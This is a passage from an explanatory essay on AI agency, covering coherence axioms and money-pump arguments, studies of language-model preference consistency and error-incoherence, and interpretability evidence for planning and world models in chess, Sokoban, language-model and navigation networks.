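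Presgraves averages his seven scores instead. In his ratings from July 2026, Siri scored higher than ChatGPT when they had a task, 1.71 to 1.57, because it received one more point for environmental agency. When they were idle, ChatGPT scored higher, 0.86 to 0.29. Averaging makes it possible to rank any two systems, but it assumes that a point on one dimension can make up for a point on any other. The scores deserve little weight, because Presgraves was the only rater and had developed the system that scored highest.

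### The argument for dividing agency

The argument runs as follows:

1. Agency is vague because it bundles several properties.
2. These properties can vary independently.
3. Each is easier to make exact than agency as a whole.
4. So researchers should study them separately.

Cases that no single scale could put in order are better evidence than vagueness that a concept is a bundle. "Tall" is vague, though it depends only on height. Chan and colleagues mention factory robots that work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. A person with locked-in syndrome needs more help to act than these robots do, but has many goals and can plan years ahead.

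Simple examples support the claim that the parts can vary independently. A navigation app plans a route to any destination, but the driver supplies the goal. A bacterium pursues goals without planning. A doctor who treats a comatose patient according to the patient's known wishes makes plans for someone else's goals. These examples concern only planning and goals, so they do not show that all five parts can vary independently. They also depend on where we draw the boundary of the system, since the driver and the app together have both a goal and a planner.

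Only some parts of agency are easier to make exact than the whole. Coherence has axioms, but Chan and colleagues did not include autonomy among their characteristics because they thought it combined distinct phenomena.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studies one part of agency separately. In one experiment, the scenarios given to participants varied an AI system's autonomy but kept its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. A system with more autonomy therefore also had more agency, so the paper could use the two terms almost interchangeably, which works only as long as the other parts stay fixed.

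A result about one part of agency might not hold once the others change. Long-term planning, for example, probably matters less in a system that can only print text than in one that can spend money. The case for studying the parts separately therefore holds only if they interact little or we can find out how they interact. Bridge principles relating the parts would help, as Q = mcΔT does for heat and temperature.

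### Objections

Critics can point out that the parts presuppose one another. Dung's definition of efficacy covers only goal-directed behaviour. His high level of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how actions lead to outcomes and to calculate their expected value, which includes world-modelling and something close to planning. He claims that all his dimensions except goal-directedness are conceptually independent of one another. He grants that a robot moving at random might, strictly speaking, behave autonomously and efficaciously, but he scores it zero on both because without goals its independence has no purpose. Someone who valued separate measurement more highly could score the robot above zero on both.

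The working definitions reduce this overlap but do not remove it. Planning involves predicted results, so it needs some kind of model, and evaluating those results needs a standard. A split can still be useful when one part depends on the other in this one-way fashion. The car's ability to predict where the cyclist will be is worth distinguishing from its ability to choose a route, even if it can't choose well without predicting. But the dependence rules out planning without any world-modelling, a combination that full independence would allow.

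Dividing agency might also just move the vagueness into the word "goal". Chan and colleagues call a system goal-directed to the extent that it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Boddy and Joseph focus on how the system keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, while Lassiter and Bent include the ability to form and understand objectives. A thermostat does well by Chan and colleagues' standard but badly by Lassiter and Bent's.

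Dung says that a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour, and if that behaviour shows an objective pattern. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, and we have to explain why the marble has no goal. One could answer that we can already predict everything the marble does from gravity and the shape of the bowl. But an engineer can predict what a thermostat does from its wiring, so this answer would also deny the thermostat a goal.

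Dividing agency may still be useful despite this objection. If the vagueness of agency lies mostly in "goal", researchers can at least study world-modelling without settling what a goal is, though they would still have no exact concept of an agent.

A more serious problem is that new lists keep appearing, with no agreed rule for choosing among them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) divides agency into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough for a concept of agency, and propose intentionality, rationality and explainability. They also treat autonomy and intentionality as more or less interchangeable, whereas Dung makes them separate dimensions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) tabulates the attributes that different authors use and lists temporal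 coherence for only one of them.

Boddy and Joseph chose the dimensions that appear most often in the literature, without claiming that they are sufficient. Frequency is a weak guide, because a popular term may itself conflate several things, as the Florentine experimenters' "degree of heat" did. Dung offers six virtues for judging an account of agency. The account should allow agents of any origin and any material, have a distinctive role in explanation, fit established usage, be determinate and be informative. These requirements are reasonable, but several of the lists could meet them. Informativeness also favours adding more dimensions, and none of the other virtues clearly limits their number.

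Carnap's stricter criterion of fruitfulness favours keeping a part that appears in general statements we could not make about agency as a whole. Few of the lists have been tested against this criterion.

### Agency without a formal definition

Some AI safety researchers doubt that agency has a formal definition, any more than *table* or *democracy* does. They treat it as a loose cluster of traits and ask which traits matter for a given purpose. For example, someone who wants to make AI systems safer might look for traits that add a lot of danger but little usefulness, then try to train systems without them.

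Others reply that a basic idea of goal-directedness lies behind the cluster, and that researchers should make it precise and then adapt it to each problem. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked this way on causation, testing formal definitions against difficult examples and adjusting them to suit the problem. His work shows that a concept can benefit from formal treatment even if no single definition suits every use, but it does not show that there is a basic idea behind the different uses of goal-directedness.

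The cluster view is compatible with dividing agency, since it also involves analysing the traits one at a time. But on this view the traits need not make up a well-defined whole. This avoids the problem of how to combine them, but it limits what a result about one trait can establish. A proof about coherent systems would be a proof about coherence, and applying it to agents in general would require a separate argument that agents are coherent.

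## Coherence: an exact theory whose application is disputed

Coherence has the most exact theory of the five parts of agency. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, which economists call utility.

### The axioms and the theorem

The preferences are between *lotteries*, which give outcomes with stated probabilities. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

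| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Comparisons fit together into a ranking |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else |

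The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ pᵢU(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢU(oᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the outcome oᵢ under X and Y. The preferences fix U except for its zero and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius scale.

Suppose someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to staying at home. Let Rome have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Leeds for certain and a 60 per cent chance of Rome, Leeds has a utility of 0.6. She should then prefer a 50 per cent chance of Leeds to a 25 per cent chance of Rome, since 0.3 is more than 0.25. She need not do this arithmetic, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of her preferences. It also takes the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences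 too.

The axioms exclude some combinations of choices that many people make. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais compared two decisions. The first is between £1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of £5 million in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning £1 million has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of £5 million to be below 1.1, and the second requires it to be above 1.1.

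### Money pumps

The usual reason for satisfying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them may be vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each trade, so it ends up with A again but 3 dollars poorer, and it loses another 3 dollars each time the cycle repeats.

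An agent that looks ahead can escape this particular pump. If it knows that it will get only these three offers, it can see that trading C for B would lead it to trade B for A. Once it has C, the real choice is therefore between C and A, so it keeps C and loses only the first dollar. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets out more careful pumps, at least one for each axiom.

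Whether a loss of money counts as exploitation also depends on what the agent cares about. A father who gives his small daughter a penny each time they swap toys gets steadily poorer, but he may be happy to pay for the game.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed how far this point extends. Take any policy and define

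U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after the history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises U because it earns 1 at every step, the most any policy could earn. The same is true of a machine that switches a lamp on and off in an arbitrary pattern. It is even true of the agent in the money pump, since U can reward each swap, and a maximiser of U would then lose the 3 dollars.

The theorem has content even when the outcomes are whole histories, because three of its axioms restrict preferences between lotteries. But someone who only watches a policy in a deterministic world never sees it choose between lotteries. As Shah points out, the axioms then require little more than a transitive ranking of histories, and one can always put the history that actually happened at the top. Describing outcomes in more detail also removes the contradiction in people's choices in Allais's example, because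 getting nothing after turning down a certain million can then have a different utility from simply getting nothing.

The axioms rule out more behaviour once we restrict what the utility function may depend on. Suppose it may depend only on what the agent owns at the end, and that more money is always better. The agent in the money pump could have kept A and its 3 dollars, but ended up with A alone, so it did not maximise any such function. This restriction is an assumption about the agent that does not follow from the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the same conclusion, that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness.

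Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training supplies the missing restriction. Developers reward AI systems for results, such as code that passes its tests, so a system that liked going round in circles would score badly and further training would change it. This is a good reason to expect some systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train them. Shah can accept it, because he disputed only the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directedness, and treated as separate the claim that people will probably build goal-directed systems.

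Grace (2021) gives a different reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses things it wants, so it has some reason to make its preferences consistent, and this pushes it towards goal-directed behaviour. But the push does not determine which goals the agent ends up with. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could make its preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three, and each reversal would give it a different favourite.

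One critic, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Simplicity might connect the two. Shah's utility function has to specify what the policy does after every history, so it is no shorter than a description of the policy, whereas "win at chess" is far shorter than a list of a chess program's moves. But requiring simplicity would again add a condition to the four axioms.

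### Incomplete preferences

Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced systems will maximise expected utility because theorems show that any other agent is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects that no such theorem exists. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

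Thornley concentrates on Completeness. In his example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she has no preference even with the dollar added, she has a *preferential gap* between the two, which Completeness forbids. She still has to pick one when offered both, so always making a choice does not show that her preferences are complete.

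A pump for such a person might start by giving her the egg and a dollar. She may swap them for the album, and may then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both she has lost a dollar for nothing. She can avoid this by following a rule against choosing any option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

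Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for Completeness. It also never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so they do not establish those axioms for her either.

Some critics object that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, because it shows that preferences that are consistent in certain ways have a utility function. This part of the dispute is verbal by Chalmers's test, because the two sides can agree on what each theorem assumes and proves without using the phrase "coherence theorem".

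They would still disagree about whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that Thornley needs a more compelling case against Completeness, and against other possible ways of constructing a Dutch book. But Thornley does not have to show that advanced systems will have preferential gaps, only that the money pumps give us little reason to expect otherwise. His rule is enough to show this for agents that can follow it.

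A stronger reply is that the rule may gradually remove the effects of the gap. If it covers the woman's whole life, the options she has turned down increasingly restrict what she may choose, and she comes to behave like someone with a complete ranking. If it resets each morning, the gap remains, but she could swap the egg and dollar for the album on Monday and the album for the egg alone on Tuesday, losing the dollar. An agent that keeps its preferential gaps therefore needs a long memory to avoid every such loss, and some of those gaps may stop affecting its choices.

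### Consistency in what language models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stated preferences of language models fit a utility function. They used 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and a list of 500 outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They gave each model two outcomes at a time and required it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

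They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For random sets of three outcomes, the probability that the largest models' preferences formed a circle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for preferences set by coin tosses. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more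 than 60 per cent of the time. The rankings of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers altered the language, wording or labels of the questions.

These regularities are impressive, but they fall short of the axioms in several ways. Mazeika and colleagues treated growing decisiveness as a sign of Completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. They could have looked for gaps by slightly improving one of two closely matched options, as in Thornley's example, and checking whether the choice changed.

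A low rate of circles also does not satisfy Transitivity, which allows none. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.5 per cent would leave about 100,000 circles, and one is enough for a money pump. The test with lotteries has a different weakness. Preferences between outcomes that are certain fix only their order, so the researchers inferred the distances between utilities from how often a model changed its answer. An agent that obeyed the axioms perfectly might fail this test if how often it changed its answer did not reflect the strength of its preferences.

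*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reviews other tests, which have given mixed results. Tak and others found widespread violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, though fewer when models did more reasoning before they answered. Chadwick and others constructed working money pumps and Dutch books against language models. No test on a finite set of options can check Continuity, because that axiom has no consequences for such a set.

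Economists have a related test that uses only purchases. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four loaves, though four apples and two loaves would have cost £8. When the prices are reversed, she spends £10 on four apples and two loaves, though her earlier basket would now cost £8. If she always wants more of both goods, no utility function fits both purchases, because each time she passed over a cheaper basket that she chose on the other occasion. On one index of consistency, where a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, she scores 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore alternatives that would have saved her 20 per cent or less. In a 2023 study, Chen and others gave GPT-3.5 similar tasks, and its average scores were above 0.997, higher than those of human subjects. But Andrews notes that the tasks involved only two goods and fairly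 few budgets, so harder tests might reveal more violations.

### Consistency in the errors that models make

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something else that they also describe as incoherence. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided a model's error into two parts, Error = Bias² + Variance, and defined

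error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and we measure error by the squared distance from it. A system that always answers 13 has an error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

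Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs of real software, and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since superseded, and usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence was higher for questions on which a model reasoned longer. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with above-median reasoning length showed more error-incoherence than the rest, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

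Among Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose with size on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. With o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged.

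Hägele and colleagues conclude that future systems will more often fail through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a system becomes more consistent. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers did not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable.

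Neither research group measured coherence as the axioms define it, and the two groups measured different things. An agent that is indifferent between answering 7 and answering 13, and decides by tossing a coin, can satisfy all four axioms, yet its error-incoherence in the earlier example is 1. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates the axioms, but it can give the same wrong answers every time and so have an error-incoherence of 0.

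The two studies also treat variation between answers in opposite ways. If a model picks the kayak in 70 per cent of samples and the horse in 30 per cent, Mazeika and colleagues count this as a weak preference for the kayak and fit a utility function to it. Hägele and colleagues would count similar variation on a question with a right answer as variance. Larger models could therefore have both more consistent average preferences and more error-incoherence on hard questions.

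### Coherence against the five marks

Coherence clearly has its own laws, and for a finite set of choices it has good measures, such as the index for shoppers. It can also vary independently of other parts of agency. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option has transitive preferences but does no planning. The company board whose majority votes form a cycle may employ excellent planners.

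The link between coherence and goal-directedness is weaker. We can infer little from a system's coherence about what it will try to bring about until someone restricts the outcomes, and the axioms allow many restrictions. Some old disputes did conflate two uses of "coherent", one for agents with a utility function and the other for systems that repeat their answers.

The mathematics of coherence is therefore mature, but researchers have not settled how to attribute coherence to a particular system. Even the boundaries of the system are unclear for language models, which can play many roles. Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases substantially less consistent. Andrews suggests testing a model within one role at a time, because it is not clear that its answers in different roles ought to agree. A model might then pass the test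 as an economist and fail it as a biotechnologist, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not determine whether that is one incoherent agent or two agents, only one of them coherent.

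## Planning and world-modelling: exact for designed systems, harder to find in learned ones

A system can satisfy the axioms of coherence however it arrives at its choices. Planning and world-modelling concern how it arrives at them, so saying that a system plans or models the world is partly a claim about what happens inside it. If someone wrote a program as a planner, an engineer can read the code to see which model it uses and which sequences of actions it compares. A neural network's inner workings come from training, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it has a model or compares sequences of actions.

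### Planning as an exact problem

Computer scientists usually state a planning problem that involves chance as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a) for taking that action. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system reached that state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

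The value V(s) of a state is the largest total of discounted rewards that the system can expect from there. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed that these values satisfy the equation

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of whatever comes next.

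Suppose a taxi driver has time for two more trips. She can take a passenger to the suburbs for £20, and the only job there will pay £10. Or she can drive empty to the airport, where she has an 80 per cent chance of a £50 fare and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of £40. Let γ be 0.9.

| First trip | Reward now | Value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | £20 | £10 | 20 + 0.9 × 10 = £29 |
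| Airport | £0 | £40 | 0 + 0.9 × 40 = £36 |

If she looks one step ahead she will go to the suburbs, and if she looks two steps ahead she will go to the airport. (If γ were below 2/3, the suburbs would be better after all.)

The Bellman equation defines the best choice but doesn't require an agent to find it by planning. A driver who had memorised the rule "go to the airport after eight o'clock" might make the same choice without considering any alternative.

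An exact definition also doesn't make the best plan easy to compute. For a decision process with finitely many states, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the full table of probabilities and rewards. But few people write out such a table. In *classical planning*, which leaves out chance, a state is described by a list of true-or-false facts, and an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is then PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for it. The two results are compatible because a short description can cover a huge number of states, with just thirty true-or-false facts allowing more than a billion.

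### Prediction, simulation and intervention

The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) make up a *transition model*. A *causal model* specifies which variables depend on which others, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened to set one of them. Either can serve as a world model. A system can do well on some tests of a world model and badly on others.

Suppose the taxi driver got her figure of 80 per cent from other drivers' records. Someone who sees a taxi waiting at the airport can use those records to *predict*, correctly, that it has an 80 per cent chance of a fare. A program that had learned the patterns in the records could also *simulate* a whole evening by generating a series of plausible trips, each based on the one before. Simulation is harder than prediction because small errors can accumulate.

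The driver, however, needs to know the effect of an *intervention*, which here means going to the airport herself. Perhaps the drivers in the records went there only when flights were due. If flights are due on half of all evenings, and the chance of a fare is 80 per cent on those evenings and 10 per cent on the others, a driver who goes without checking has a 45 per cent chance of a fare. The airport is then worth 0.9 × £22.50, or £20.25, and she should take the passenger to the suburbs. A program could predict and simulate the records perfectly and still give her the wrong advice, because the records contain no evening on which someone went to the airport regardless of the flights.

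### Three criteria for learned systems

Claims that a trained network plans or has a world model rest on three criteria. The first is behaviour, such as solving problems that seem to require looking ahead. The second is a decodable representation. Researchers look for one with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a fact, such as the next move, from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The third is causal use, which researchers test by changing the activations that seem to carry the fact and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

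Decoding future outputs from a model's internal states is weak evidence that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos requires no plan. Probes also sometimes find information that a network never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which probes can detect, from "causally active planning sites". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise counts a model as planning only if an internal feature both encodes a later word and influences it.

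### Chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

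In fast games on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent with search and 56.1 per cent using only its move-choosing network. The new network could not have memorised the answers, because only about 1 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

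By the criterion of behaviour, this looks like planning. But Stockfish had searched extensively to produce the estimates, and the network might have learned to approximate the results without searching itself. The network does not seem to have followed a plan from one move to the next. When several moves led to a certain win, it sometimes switched between ways of winning and risked a draw. This happened because the scoring gave every certain win the same value and the network had no memory of its own moves, so it doesn't show whether the network looks ahead while choosing a single move.

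In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this question in another network, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines the network with search, but they studied the network alone. It has separate activations for each square of the board, which makes information easier to locate. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move.

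Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where White's second move would end, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares unconnected with these moves or with the alteration, the most influential produced a fall of only 0.55. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random parameters.

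This is good evidence of both representation and causal use, though only for look-ahead. The experiments followed a single line of play in difficult puzzles that the network solves, whereas planning, as defined here, requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the computations behind rival moves in a newer Leela network run largely in parallel. In one position White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced the checkmate's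 low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer gave the correct move but the full network gave a different one. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

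The network's look-ahead was working in these puzzles. A probe could decode the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, and interfering with the activations for that move made the correct first move less likely. The network's estimate of who would win favoured the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

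So a network can represent the right continuation, and that representation can influence its output without determining what it does. Someone judging only by behaviour would have concluded that the network failed to look ahead.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, but his result concerns levels of every size. An 8-by-8 level with four boxes has fewer than 39 million arrangements, few enough for a computer to search.

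Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play such levels by trial and error. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers built in neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

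They trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the results usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

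To test whether the agent's representations affect its behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short way or a long way to the boxes. It normally took the short way. When they altered its activations to represent the long way instead, it solved the level by that route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. Random alterations of about the same size succeeded in about 30 per cent. In similar levels with two routes for a box, altering the activations to represent a different route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts.

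This is the clearest case of learned planning among these examples, because it meets all three criteria. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues show examples where the agent starts on an attractive route that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one. These suggest evaluation, but an agent could also correct a route without comparing it with another.

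### Language models

Language models can write out a readable plan before they answer, but it is harder to tell whether they plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and others on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". It had an internal feature for the rhyming word before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers changed such features, the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed too.

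Hanna and Ameisen turn this into a definition with two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that fit the later one. They tested both on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" if it is going to produce "accountant".

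The models came from the Qwen-3 family and ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. All of them usually produced "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never produced "an", while the largest did so in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Switching off the features for words like "accountant" made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying these features fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The same changes had almost no effect on "a", perhaps because the models produce the more common article by default.

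The larger models completed more than half of a set of couplets with a correct rhyme. They often chose a rhyme in advance but, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, seldom chose the earlier words to prepare for it. A model could do both without comparing one sequence with another. Choosing "an" to suit "accountant" is at most a borderline case of planning under the definition used here, though larger models may do more.

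### Maps and orbits

Researchers have applied the same criteria to world models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Each network received a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "east" or "north", and learned to predict the next move.

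A common test of such a network is whether the next move it predicts is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test is by imagining a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. The *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same place and have the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test uses routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are possible in one but not the other. They ran both tests on networks trained on different kinds of route.

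| Training routes | Next move possible | Location decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both new tests. The network in the first row also found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips, so neither its skill nor the probe gave reason to suspect a problem. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone don't explain the result.

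The researchers tested the practical effect with detours. When they replaced about one move in a hundred with a different legal move, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99 per cent to about two-thirds. But the random-walk network still produced valid routes more than 90 per cent of the time when they replaced half of its moves, even though it scored only 0.50 for compression. Two routes fail the compression test if the network treats even one continuation differently, so a low score shows that a map is inconsistent but not how much harm the inconsistency does.

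These tests measure outputs, so they do not show whether the networks used the locations that the probe decoded. In 2023 Kenneth Li and others had tested for this kind of use in a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. When they edited the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two networks from that research. The one trained on artificial games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same position.

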